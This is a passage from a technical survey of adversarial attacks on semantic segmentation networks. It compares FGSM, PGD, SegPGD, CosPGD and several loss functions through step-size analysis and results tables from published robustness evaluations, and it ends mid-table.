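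Networks built on a ResNet backbone were more robust than those built on the older VGG. The most robust network on VOC was a version of DeepLab v2 that processes each image at three scales, and Arnab and colleagues recommended networks of this kind for safety-critical uses. On Cityscapes, Dilated-Net was little more robust than E-Net despite having 341 times as many parameters. These findings all come from attacks of at most 36 steps.

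### A step count tied to the budget

The rule for the number of steps comes from Kurakin and colleagues. With ε in grey levels and a step size of one grey level, Arnab and colleagues write it as:

T = min( ε + 4, ⌈1.25ε⌉ )

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At ε = 8 the two terms are 12 and 10, so the attack takes 10 steps. At ε = 0.25 it takes one. Kurakin and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic that gives the attack enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable.

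The table gives PSPNet's mIoU (%) under FGSM and the untargeted iterative attack. Without an attack, PSPNet scores 75.9% on VOC and 74.4% on Cityscapes.

| ε (grey levels) | Iterative steps | VOC, FGSM | VOC, iterative | Cityscapes, FGSM | Cityscapes, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 40.2 |
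| 2 | 3 | 39.8 | 30.8 | 46.0 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 36.3 | 16.4 |
| 8 | 10 | 29.2 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 20 | 26.7 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 32 | 36 | 21.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

At the two smallest budgets, the iterative attack is identical to FGSM. It takes a single step of one grey level, which exceeds the budget, and the projection cuts the perturbation back to ε. The scores at these budgets therefore don't measure the effect of iteration, even in the columns labelled as iterative attacks.

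At ε = 1 the iterative attack takes two steps, and on VOC it does less damage than FGSM to eight of the nine networks. The largest difference is 8.6 points, for DeepLab v2 with a VGG backbone. The step size probably explains this. The first step already moves a colour value by the whole budget. If the gradient then keeps its sign, the projection holds the value there, and if the sign reverses, the second step returns the value to its original level. Cancelling the first step does not always weaken the attack, though, because on Cityscapes the same two steps do more damage than FGSM to all six networks.

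On VOC, the iterative attack does more damage than FGSM to six of the nine networks at ε = 2 and to all nine from ε = 4 upwards. The choice of attack also changes which networks look robust. At ε = 8, PSPNet ranks third of nine under FGSM but seventh under the ten-step iterative attack. FCN8s with a VGG backbone is 9.3 points behind PSPNet under FGSM (19.9% against 29.2%) but 2.2 points ahead under the iterative attack (10.0% against 7.8%).

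Results on Cityscapes differ at large budgets. FGSM does more damage than the iterative attack to one of the six networks at ε = 8, to two at ε = 16 and to five at ε = 32. Arnab and colleagues called this unexpected, since FGSM searches along a single line through the space of images. They suggested that networks trained on Cityscapes may learn weights that are more susceptible to single-step attacks because its scenes vary less than those of VOC.

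The step rule may also explain part of this result. At ε = 32 the iterative attack takes 36 steps of one grey level, so a colour value reaches the edge of the budget only if at most two steps go in the opposite direction. FGSM moves every value by 32 levels at once. But the same rule applied on VOC, where the iterative attack lowered the scores of all nine networks more than FGSM did at ε = 32, so the shortage of steps can't fully explain the result. Whatever the cause, the FGSM image was within the iterative attack's budget, so wherever FGSM left a lower score, the iterative attack had failed to find a stronger perturbation that its budget allowed.

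Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar on an ImageNet classifier. The iterative attack did more damage than FGSM at budgets below about 48 grey levels and then stopped improving, while FGSM continued to lower accuracy, almost to zero at 128. They attributed this to FGSM adding so much noise at large budgets that people could no longer recognise the images either.

A rule that ties T to ε also makes robustness curves harder to interpret. In the table, moving from ε = 8 to ε = 32 quadruples the budget and gives the attack 3.6 times as many steps, so the drop in the iterative columns reflects both changes.

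### From one step to a hundred

Gu and colleagues fixed the perturbation budget at 8/255 and changed only the attack. One of their models is a PSPNet trained on Cityscapes with three-step PGD adversarial training.

| Attack | Forward-backward passes per image | mIoU (%) | Share of unattacked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.28 | 100% |
| FGSM | 1 | 57.5 | 81% |
| PGD10 | 10 | 28.79 | 40% |
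| PGD20 | 20 | 17.3 | 24% |
| PGD40 | 40 | 9.29 | 13% |
| PGD100 | 100 | 3.95 | 6% |

The model appears to keep four fifths of its performance after FGSM but has almost none left after 100 steps. Going from 10 to 20 steps removes 40% of the remaining score, and from 20 to 40 removes another 46% of what is left. Stopping at 10 steps would have given a score seven times higher than the one at 100.

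Gu and colleagues attribute the need for so many steps to pixels that are already misclassified, whose large losses can dominate the gradient. But changing the loss has little effect on a single-step attack. A version of FGSM that ignores these pixels leaves this model with a score of 56.53%, only one point lower than FGSM does. Going from one step to ten lowers the score by 28.7 points.

FGSM also makes an undefended model look more robust than it is. A normally trained PSPNet on Cityscapes scores 43.76% under FGSM, but only 0.96% after ten PGD steps and 0.27% after 100. On VOC the corresponding scores are 36.76%, 5.21% and 3.37%.

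A step count that suffices for one model may not suffice for another. On Cityscapes, 10 steps do nearly all the possible damage to the undefended PSPNet, but they leave the adversarially trained one with more than 28% mIoU, most of which a longer attack can remove. Anyone who chooses 10 steps because the undefended model's score has stopped falling will therefore overestimate the defended model's robustness and the benefit of the defence. The defence appears to add 27.8 points at 10 steps but 3.7 at 100.

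### Rankings that depend on the number of steps

Gu and colleagues ran the same attacks on five defended PSPNet models for Cityscapes. The table gives mIoU in per cent. "PGD-3" means adversarial training with three PGD steps, and "SegPGD-3" means the same with SegPGD, which weights the pixels differently. DDC-AT also uses three steps.

| Training | Unattacked | PGD10 | PGD20 | PGD40 | PGD100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
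| DDC-AT | 71.86 | 24.40 | 20.90 | 17.93 | 12.97 |
| PGD-3 | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.3 | 9.29 | 3.95 |
| SegPGD-3 | 71.01 | 33.52 | 25.23 | 19.22 | 13.04 |
| PGD-7 | 69.85 | 26.00 | 24.75 | 23.86 | 22.80 |
| SegPGD-7 | 70.21 | 27.13 | 25.56 | 24.29 | 23.13 |

PGD-3 beats DDC-AT by 4.4 points at 10 steps but loses to it by 9.0 points at 100, with the order changing somewhere between 10 and 20 steps. On VOC the reverse happens, with DDC-AT ahead at 10 steps and behind at 100. Tests at 10 steps and at 100 would therefore rank the two methods differently on each dataset, even without measurement errors.

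The apparent benefit of more training steps also depends on the number of attack steps. At 10 attack steps, the two models trained with three steps of PGD or SegPGD lead the table, but at 100 the seven-step models lead by almost 10 points. The 10-step results alone would suggest that the extra computation of seven-step training was wasted. The ranking probably changes because a model trained against short attacks learns mainly to resist short attacks. Gu and colleagues describe an extreme case from image classification, in which models trained with ordinary single-step attacks resist only single-step attacks.

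Other attacks can distort the comparison even more. On VOC, Gu and colleagues also tested their models with DeepFool, a classification attack designed to find a small perturbation that just crosses a decision boundary. DDC-AT scores 67.76% under DeepFool, the best of the five defended PSPNets and 8 points below its unattacked score. Under PGD100 it scores 10.51%, the worst of the five. The two seven-step models have the two lowest scores under DeepFool, 45.05% and 51.44%, and the two highest under PGD100, 16.97% and 19.23%. DeepFool is also iterative, but it is not designed to misclassify as many pixels as the budget allows, so an iterative attack is not necessarily a strong test.

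Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. Gu and colleagues report the DDC-AT PSPNet's VOC scores in both the paper and the supplement, and the two sets differ by up to 0.33 points. They don't explain why, but random starting points could cause a difference of this size. The 0.07-point difference between DDC-AT and SegPGD-3 on Cityscapes at 100 steps is much smaller.

### Choosing the step size

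A step moves a colour value by at most α, so T steps from the clean image move it by at most αT. To use the whole budget, an attack must satisfy

αT ≥ ε

If the step size α multiplied by the number of steps T is less than ε, the true budget is αT, regardless of the reported ε. For example, ten steps of 0.001 at a nominal ε of 0.03 amount to an attack at 0.01.

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the values Gu and colleagues use, a three-step attack only just meets the condition. With a random start it often falls short. If the gradient signs stay constant, half of the colour values then reach the edge after three steps, the other half end up spread between the original colour and the edge, and the average change is three quarters of ε.

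Meeting the condition is only the minimum. PGD100 with the same step size could cover 33 times the budget. Nearly all of its steps therefore revise earlier changes, moving colour values back and forth as the gradients change sign. The scores above show how much these revisions matter.

Steps that are too large make PGD imprecise. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so PGD does not take smaller steps as it approaches a maximum of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on a single colour value and is highest when that value has changed by 0.005. Starting from zero with α = 0.01, the attack alternates between 0.01 and 0, and never gets closer than 0.005 to the best point. With α = 0.002, it soon alternates between 0.004 and 0.006, each 0.001 from the best point.

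The possible end points become coarse as well. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, a value that has once touched the edge of its range can only take seven positions from then on: −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. When α equals ε only three remain, and when α is 2ε or more, every value jumps between −ε and ε. (Clipping to valid colours can add others for very dark or very bright values.)

An attack on a real image changes hundreds of thousands of values at once, and a gradient computed before a large step may describe the loss poorly after it. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) argue in *CosPGD* that their attack's gradient changes smoothly from step to step if α is small enough. The choice of loss also affects how much the gradient changes. On a DeepLabv3 for VOC, they observed that gradients changed direction more often between iterations under PGD and SegPGD than under CosPGD.

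Steps that are too small waste computation and may leave the attack short of the perturbation limit. Croce and colleagues considered step sizes of 0.0001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.006 when they set up SegPGD and CosPGD with 300 iterations. Because 300 steps of 0.0001 add up to 0.03, the smallest step size fails the reach condition at 8/255 (0.0314), even if no gradient ever changes sign.

The table gives the step size they used at each budget. The last two columns follow from their values by arithmetic.

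| ε | Step size α | How chosen | α as a share of ε | Steps from centre to edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 0.0008 | Extrapolated | 82% | 2 |
| 0.5/255 | 0.0009 | Extrapolated | 46% | 3 |
| 1/255 | 0.001 | Extrapolated | 26% | 4 |
| 2/255 | 0.002 | Extrapolated | 26% | 4 |
| 4/255 | 0.003 | Grid search | 19% | 6 |
| 8/255 | 0.005 | Grid search | 16% | 7 |
| 12/255 | 0.006 | Extrapolated | 13% | 8 |

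At the two tuned budgets, the best step was between a sixth and a fifth of ε. At 0.25/255, the extrapolated step is more than four fifths of ε, close to the coarse setting that Arnab and colleagues used at one grey level. Smaller steps might have made SegPGD and CosPGD stronger at this budget, so step size may partly explain why they trail the ensemble of Croce and colleagues, who did not test this.

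The best step size also depends on the number of steps. A short attack needs large steps to make enough progress, while a long one can use smaller steps and end closer to a maximum of the loss. Gu and colleagues took their α of 0.01 from earlier work and used it for both PGD10 and PGD100. Croce and colleagues chose half that step size for 300 steps at the same budget, though they used different losses and did not try 0.01. The PGD100 scores of Gu and colleagues may therefore still be higher than they would be under a 100-step attack with a tuned step size.

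A fixed step can overshoot, so the last image is not always the most damaging one. Croce and colleagues kept the image with the highest loss from each run of SegPGD and CosPGD. This adds almost no computation, but in segmentation the image with the highest loss may not be the one with the fewest correct pixels. The alternative is to count correct pixels at every step and keep the image with the fewest. Other attacks, such as APGD, shrink the step during the run.

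### What a flat curve means

Plotting the score against the number of steps shows whether an attack has run for long enough. Between 10 and 100 steps, the PGD-7 model's score on Cityscapes drops only from 26.00% to 22.80%. PGD with cross-entropy and this step size has nearly stopped improving against this model, and another hundred steps would probably change little. A more damaging perturbation may still exist within the budget.

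The entries are points of mIoU lost on Cityscapes per doubling of the step count, because equal ratios of computation are easier to compare than equal differences. The range from 40 to 100 steps is about 1.3 doublings.

| Training | 10 to 20 steps | 20 to 40 steps | 40 to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| PGD-3 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| PGD-7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

PGD-7 still loses almost a percentage point each time the number of attack steps doubles. DDC-AT shows no sign of levelling off, so its 12.97% at 100 steps, where the experiment ended, is not a lower limit. PGD-3's decline slows simply because it has less than 10% left to lose after 40 steps.

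When a model's score levels off as PGD steps increase, an attack with a different loss can help test whether the model is robust or PGD has stalled. Gu and colleagues made this comparison on VOC, running PGD and SegPGD for 100 steps each. The model trained with three PGD steps lost only 2.0 points between PGD40 and PGD100, but SegPGD lowered its score by a further 4.2 points, from 13.89% to 9.67%. The model trained with seven steps had a flatter PGD curve, and SegPGD lowered its score only from 16.97% to 16.20%. This suggests that its plateau was a more reliable sign of robustness, although a single alternative attack is weak evidence.

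Croce and colleagues ran their ensemble on the robust VOC UPerNet with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 iterations. Accuracy and mIoU fell substantially up to 300 iterations, but going from 300 to 500 lowered them by only about 0.1 points at both 8/255 and 12/255, so they stopped at 300. Combining different attacks still helped at 300 iterations. They report that the strongest single attack in the ensemble leaves 73.9% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 71.7% for the whole ensemble.

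In Arnab and colleagues' experiments, the three-scale DeepLab v2's score levels off as the budget of the untargeted iterative attack grows, falling to 20.9%, 16.3% and 14.0% at 8, 16 and 32 grey levels. The targeted version, with the same number and size of steps, lowers the score to 15.5%, 9.1% and 7.1%. About half of the score that remained under the untargeted attack at 32 grey levels was therefore due to the choice of objective.

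Accuracy can also level off as iterations increase because the gradients are uninformative. Arnab and colleagues compared FCN8s with CRF-RNN, which adds to the same network a conditional random field, a final stage that encourages similar neighbouring pixels to share a label. CRF-RNN looked clearly more robust under FGSM and the untargeted iterative attack, but the two networks barely differed under targeted attacks. FGSM perturbations computed on plain FCN8s also did more damage to CRF-RNN than those computed on CRF-RNN itself, so attacks using CRF-RNN's own gradients had missed some damaging perturbations.

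They traced the effect to the model's confidence. CRF-RNN gives its chosen label a probability of 99.1% on average, against 95.2% for FCN8s, and confident predictions produce a small loss with a weak gradient. A targeted attack avoids the problem because the loss for the least likely class is large. An untargeted attack run for longer would have followed the same weak gradients, and the model's score could easily have stayed high as the iterations increased.

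When a model includes randomness, an attack needs better gradients at each step, which more steps alone may not provide. Arnab and colleagues recompressed each attacked image as a JPEG of random quality before passing it to DeepLab v2, and the mIoU under the targeted iterative attack at 8 grey levels rose from 15.5% to 47.7%. When they averaged the attack's gradient over 10 random recompressions at every step, computing it as if compression left the image unchanged, the mIoU fell to 19.7%. The adapted attack needs about ten times as many forward-backward passes for the same number of steps, so the step count alone does not show how much computation it uses.

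## The loss the attack maximises

FGSM and PGD usually maximise the cross-entropy averaged over all pixels, the loss most segmentation models train on. This choice can make a model look far more robust than it is, even after many attack steps. On the robust VOC UPerNet at 12/255, Matyasko and colleagues measured pixel accuracy after 300 steps as 53.1% with cross-entropy and 30.7% with a different loss.

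### Why averaged cross-entropy favours wrong pixels

Let p be the probability the model assigns to a pixel's correct class, and pₖ the probability it assigns to any other class k. The pixel's cross-entropy is −log p. Its derivative is p − 1 with respect to the correct class's logit and pₖ with respect to the logit of class k. The squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits is therefore (1 − p)² plus the sum of pₖ² over the wrong classes.

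The wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p. Their squares add up to at least (1 − p)²/(K − 1), which happens when they are all equal, and to no more than 1 − p, because squaring a probability never increases it. From this Croce and colleagues derive

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖gradient‖² ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p)

Both bounds grow as p falls, so the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones the model already gets most wrong. The upper bound can be tightened to 2(1 − p)², because the squares of positive numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. With 21 classes, the length of the gradient is then between 1.02 and 1.41 times (1 − p), so 1 − p is a fair approximation of a pixel's weight in the attack.

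If one pixel is still correct with p = 0.9 and another is already wrong with p = 0.05, their weights are about 0.10 and 0.95. When both respond equally strongly to the same colour value but in opposite directions, the sum is 0.10 − 0.95 = −0.85, so the step follows the sign of the wrong pixel's term. This makes the wrong pixel more wrong and the correct pixel harder to flip.

The loss shows the same imbalance. Lowering p from 0.05 to 0.005 at the misclassified pixel raises the total loss by 2.30 without changing a label. The increase is only 0.81 when p falls from 0.9 to 0.4 at the correctly classified pixel, although that could well change its label.

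A small share of wrong pixels can dominate a whole image in this way. If a model labels 95% of the pixels correctly with p = 0.99 and the other 5% wrongly with p = 0.1, the wrong pixels carry 83% of the total weight before the attack starts. Gu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet on VOC and plotted the loss from correct and wrong pixels separately. The wrong pixels made up most of the loss.

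In segmentation, FGSM and PGD take the sign of the gradient after the loss is summed over pixels, so the pixels' relative weights affect the perturbation. An image classifier has one output per image, so its loss has only one weight, which the sign function discards.

These weights describe the gradient with respect to the logits. The gradient with respect to the image also depends on how strongly each colour value influences each pixel's logits, so the weights show which pixels a loss emphasises but aren't enough to predict every step of the attack.

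### SegPGD and SegFGSM

SegPGD, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022, splits the loss into correct and wrong pixels and weights the two parts differently:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ(correct pixels) Lᵢ + λ/N · Σ(wrong pixels) Lᵢ

λ(t) = (t − 1)/(2T)

Here t is the current step, from 1 to T. At the first step λ is 0, and only correctly classified pixels count towards the loss. By the last step λ is almost ½, the value at which all pixels have equal weight, as in ordinary PGD.

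In the two-pixel example, the weights start at 0.10 for the correct pixel and 0 for the wrong one. If the probabilities stayed the same, the wrong pixel would have the larger weight again from step 21 of a 100-step attack, when λ passes 0.095. SegPGD therefore corrects the imbalance mainly early in the run.

Gu and colleagues increase λ during the attack because keeping it at 0 worked poorly over many steps. As the perturbation changes, the model can again correctly classify pixels that the loss ignores. Small constant values of λ had a similar drawback. Logarithmic and exponential schedules did about as well as the linear one.

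The same formula gives λ = 0 for the one-step version, SegFGSM. The paper's text gives the value as 1, which must be a misprint, because λ = 1 would count only the pixels that are already misclassified. At 8/255, SegFGSM lowered mIoU by 4.8 to 6.0 points more than FGSM did on four undefended models (PSPNet and DeepLabv3, each on VOC and Cityscapes), but by only 0.9 to 2.9 points more on adversarially trained versions of the same models.

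Gu and colleagues tested the iterative attack on the same eight models, with ε = 8/255, α = 0.01 and up to 100 steps, and SegPGD consistently beat PGD at equal step counts. It also did more damage to PSPNets trained against SegPGD itself. On VOC, the model trained with three SegPGD steps scored 14.49% mIoU under 100 steps of PGD and 10.34% under 100 steps of SegPGD, and the one trained with seven steps scored 19.23% and 17.03%. SegPGD perturbations also transferred better from an adversarially trained PSPNet to a DeepLabv3 with the same kind of training, which scored 12.38% with them and 15.98% with PGD perturbations.

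SegPGD's main weakness is that a pixel's weight depends only on whether its predicted label is correct. Early in the attack, a tiny change that moves a pixel across the decision boundary cuts its weight from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that these jumps make the gradient direction fluctuate and slow the attack.

### CosPGD

Agnihotri and colleagues replace this switch with a continuous weight. CosPGD multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, written as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

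weight = p / √(Σₖ pₖ²)

where the sum covers all K classes. If a single other class holds the rest of the probability, this weight is 0.994 for the correct pixel and 0.053 for the wrong one. After multiplication by 1 − p, the two pixels count for 0.099 and 0.050, so the correct pixel has twice the influence of the wrong one. The wrong pixel keeps some weight throughout, and CosPGD needs no schedule to bring it back. The weight also changes smoothly. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that a small change in the logits can cause only a proportionally small change in the cosine. Since the cosine doesn't require a yes-or-no notion of correctness, the method extends to tasks with continuous outputs, such as optical flow.

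These figures are for a gradient taken with the cosine held constant. Differentiating the cosine too gives a different attack. With two classes, the product of cosine and cross-entropy is largest at p ≈ 0.4 and shrinks below that, so the full gradient would push the misclassified pixel's p back up from 0.05. Anyone who reimplements CosPGD needs to check whether their code differentiates the cosine.

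The original tests used mostly undefended models. On a DeepLabv3 for VOC at 8/255, 100 steps with α = 0.01 left 6.79% mIoU under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD. A SegFormer for ADE20K gave the following mIoU scores (%) with the same step size:

| ε | Steps | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 10 | 5.36 | 3.69 | 2.18 |
| 2/255 | 100 | 3.30 | 2.19 | 1.37 |
| 8/255 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
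| 8/255 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

CosPGD is the strongest attack in every row, but all three bring the model's score close to zero, and differences of a point or less are weak evidence of how the attacks would compare against a robust model. An example image from VOC shows more about how they differ. After 40 steps of PGD or SegPGD, the model gave most of the image a single label, which was the correct one for one region, so that region was still labelled correctly. CosPGD changed the label of that region too.

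Agnihotri and colleagues also attacked the robust VOC UPerNet, optimising every loss with APGD, which adapts its step size. The table shows pixel accuracy (%) at 12/255.

| Loss | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD with softmax | 55.27 | 42.05 | 35.97 | 34.63 |
| SegPGD | 58.12 | 48.30 | 39.34 | 35.85 |
| CosPGD with sigmoid | 65.45 | 54.46 | 48.74 | 47.39 |

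CosPGD leads SegPGD by 6.3 points at 30 steps and by 1.2 at 300, so its advantage is mostly speed. Measured by mIoU, SegPGD is the stronger attack at 300 steps, with 11.27% against 12.66% under CosPGD.

The last row shows how much a small change in the formula can matter. Croce and colleagues describe CosPGD with a sigmoid instead of the softmax. The sigmoid converts each logit separately to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel has a logit of 8 for the correct class, 12 for one wrong class and large negative values for the rest. With the softmax, the correct class's probability and the pixel's weight are both 0.018. The sigmoid turns both 8 and 12 into almost 1, so the weight is 0.71. A clearly misclassified pixel then keeps most of its influence, which probably explains why the attack is weaker.

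This also changes how to read the comparison by Croce and colleagues, where much of the apparent weakness of CosPGD and SegPGD came from how the attacks were set up. CosPGD left the same UPerNet with 56.6% accuracy at 12/255, but they ran it with ordinary PGD, presumably in the sigmoid form. Accuracy is 47.4% with the sigmoid and APGD, and 34.6% with the softmax and APGD. The optimiser would thus account for about 9 points of the difference and the sigmoid for about 13. The optimiser has a similar effect on SegPGD, which left 45.3% accuracy in their test and leaves 35.9% with APGD.

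### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The losses that Croce and colleagues proposed in 2023 include one that discounts wrong pixels without an added weight. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two probability distributions are from their average. If P is the model's distribution for a pixel, E the correct answer and M = (P + E)/2, then

L = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(E ‖ M)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This loss cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. Its gradient with respect to the logits equals that of cross-entropy multiplied by

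½ · p · log( (1 + p)/p )

This factor goes to zero with p, so a pixel that is wrong with near certainty has almost no influence on the next step.

With the Jensen-Shannon loss, the correct example pixel gets a weight of 0.034 and the wrong one 0.072, so the wrong pixel counts for about 2 times as much instead of 9.5. If the wrong pixel's p were 0.001 instead of 0.05, its weight would be 0.0035, a tenth of the correct pixel's. The loss gives little weight to pixels that are very wrong, but not to those that are moderately wrong. The weight is largest at p ≈ 0.32, where a pixel may be narrowly correct or narrowly wrong, depending on the other classes.

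Keeping some weight on pixels near the decision boundary helps stop them from reverting, but it leaves less weight for confident correct pixels. This becomes a drawback at large budgets, where the attack could flip many of those confident pixels.

Croce and colleagues point out that a gradient that vanishes on the worst errors would be undesirable in image classification, because it makes confident wrong predictions hard to change. It is also unhelpful in training, since a model needs to learn from its errors. When they used their new losses for adversarial training, they saw no improvement over cross-entropy, so a loss that is good for attacking a segmentation model is not necessarily good for training one.

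### Masked cross-entropy

Masked cross-entropy drops wrong pixels altogether:

L = −log p if the pixel is correct, and 0 otherwise

The example pixels get weights of 0.10 and 0. This is SegPGD with λ = 0 at every step, and Gu and colleagues classify DAG the same way.

Maximising the loss over only the correctly classified pixels can make the attack oscillate. Suppose that one pixel is correct, with probability p = 0.55 for its true class, and another is wrong, with p = 0.45. Suppose also that changing a single colour value raises p for one pixel and lowers it for the other. Only the correct pixel contributes to the gradient, so the next step may make it wrong and the other pixel correct. The step after that may reverse both changes.

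The mask also makes the loss a poor measure of progress. A pixel on the decision boundary between two classes has a loss of about 0.69, which the mask sets to 0 once the pixel is misclassified, so the total loss can fall as the attack succeeds. APGD uses the total loss to decide when to shrink its step, so Croce and colleagues apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

Gu and colleagues found masking worse than their growing λ, but Croce and colleagues found it the best of five single attacks, measured by accuracy, in 11 of 18 combinations of model and budget. Their different optimisers may explain this apparent contradiction. A fixed step of 0.01 is a third of the budget at 8/255 and can easily push a pixel back over the boundary. APGD takes smaller steps when progress stalls, which should reduce the oscillation. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

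The size of the budget also matters. Croce and colleagues compared masked cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon loss on six robust models, using the same optimiser. The entries are pixel accuracy in per cent, with masked cross-entropy first and Jensen-Shannon second.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 83.3 / 81.8 | 53.4 / 53.7 | 14.9 / 20.7 |
| UPerNet, VOC | 89.2 / 88.7 | 74.0 / 73.9 | 31.5 / 38.6 |
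| Larger UPerNet, VOC | 89.7 / 89.3 | 73.6 / 74.3 | 31.2 / 39.0 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 56.8 / 55.9 | 28.5 / 28.5 | 3.7 / 5.2 |
| Larger UPerNet, ADE20K | 58.6 / 57.6 | 31.3 / 30.9 | 4.6 / 6.2 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 56.9 / 55.6 | 36.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 11.2 |

On every model, the Jensen-Shannon loss is stronger at 4/255 and masking is stronger at 12/255. Croce and colleagues conjecture that a large budget pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely revert, so the attack can ignore them. With a small budget, many pixels stay close to the boundary, and the attack has to keep the misclassified ones wrong while it changes the rest.

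### A loss aimed at mIoU

All the losses so far treat a road pixel and a pedestrian pixel alike, although flipping the pedestrian pixel usually lowers mIoU far more. Attacking mIoU directly is difficult because it pools counts over the whole test set, so the effect of changing one image depends on all the others. Croce and colleagues solve this with an upper bound that splits into a separate term for each image.

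For a class s, let TP be its correctly labelled pixels, FN its pixels with another label, and FP the pixels of other classes that received its label. Then

IoU = TP/(TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP/(TP + FN)

because leaving out FP can only make the denominator smaller. The right-hand side is the accuracy on class s. Averaging over classes gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σₛ TPₛ/Nₛ

where Nₛ is the number of pixels in class s. The right-hand side is class-balanced accuracy. Every correct pixel of class s adds 1/(K·Nₛ) to it regardless of what happens elsewhere, so an attack can lower it one image at a time.

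The bound can be close. In the earlier example with road, car and pedestrian pixels, class-balanced accuracy is 84.4% and mIoU is 83.1%. They fall to 60.0% and 56.8% after the attack that makes the model label the remaining pedestrian pixels as road.

The matching loss is masked cross-entropy divided by the size of the pixel's class. In the same example, which has 170 road and 15 pedestrian pixels, a correctly classified pedestrian pixel weighs 170/15 ≈ 11 times as much as a correctly classified road pixel with the same p. The division doesn't change the relative weights of the two example pixels, since the wrong one still gets zero. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training set to avoid using information about the test set.

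Ignoring FP can make an attack less effective at lowering mIoU. Suppose an attack on the original predictions turns ten road pixels into pedestrian ones. Class-balanced accuracy falls by only 2.0 points, but mIoU falls by 11.7, because the false pedestrian pixels reduce the IoU of that small class from 73% to 44%. The balanced loss doesn't favour such changes, since it depends on which pixels are wrong but not on their new labels.

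It still works well in practice, leaving the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of the 18 cases. On the robust VOC UPerNet at 12/255, it left a lower mIoU than ordinary masking (6.7% against 10.3%) but a higher accuracy (36.9% against 31.5%). At 4/255 it was the weakest of the five on both measures. An attack that works well on one measure may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

### Tsallis cross-entropy

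Matyasko and colleagues use a family of losses with an adjustable parameter q:

L = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For q below 1, the loss of a pixel cannot exceed 1/(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to p is −p^(−q), which is the derivative of cross-entropy, −1/p, multiplied by p^(1−q). A pixel's approximate weight is then

p^(1−q) · (1 − p)

The first factor suppresses wrong pixels and the second suppresses confident correct ones. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the product is largest at

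p = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

At q = 0, the loss is 1 − p and the weight peaks at p = 0.5. The two example pixels get weights of 0.09 and 0.0475, so the correct one has almost twice the weight of the other. At q = −2, the weights are 0.073 and 0.0001, which is close to masking but without the jump at the boundary.

The difficulty is choosing q. Matyasko and colleagues ran 300 steps with each of six fixed values. These are the accuracies (%) of the robust VOC UPerNet:

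| q | Peak at p = | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 90.0 | 76.4 | 32.3 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 89.7 | 75.1 | 31.6 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 89.3 | 73.9 | 31.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 88.9 | 73.1 | 34.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 88.8 | 73.9 | 38.5 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0 | 89.0 | 77.4 | 52.4 |

The best q falls from 0.5 to 0 to −1 as the budget grows. A robust Segmenter on ADE20K gives the same sequence. This fits Croce and colleagues' explanation for masking. A small budget can flip only uncertain pixels, and a very low q gives those little weight. At q = −3, a correct pixel with p = 0.3 gets less than a tenth of the weight of one with p = 0.9, even though it is probably much easier to flip. A large budget can also flip confident pixels, and a low q directs the attack towards them.

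The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On a DDC-AT PSPNet for Cityscapes, the q that lowered accuracy most was −2 at a budget of 0.25/255 but −1 at both 0.5/255 and 1/255. For mIoU, the most damaging q was −1 at the middle budget and 0 at the other two. No fixed q gave the strongest attack for every model, budget and score.

TsallisPGD therefore changes q during the attack. Matyasko and colleagues tested six linear schedules on held-out validation images and chose the one that rises from −2 to 1. The attack starts by focusing on confident correct pixels and ends with ordinary cross-entropy, much as SegPGD does, but the weights change smoothly with p.

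### Six losses under the same conditions

Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with APGD but ran the older SegPGD and CosPGD losses with ordinary PGD. Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses, all with the same optimiser (APGD with a gradually shrinking budget), 300 iterations and one random start. They tested seven models at three budgets each and ranked the attacks from 1 (strongest) to 6 in each of the 21 settings. The last three columns show accuracy (%) for the robust VOC UPerNet.

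| Loss | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 53.1 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 88.7 | 73.0 | 35.9 |
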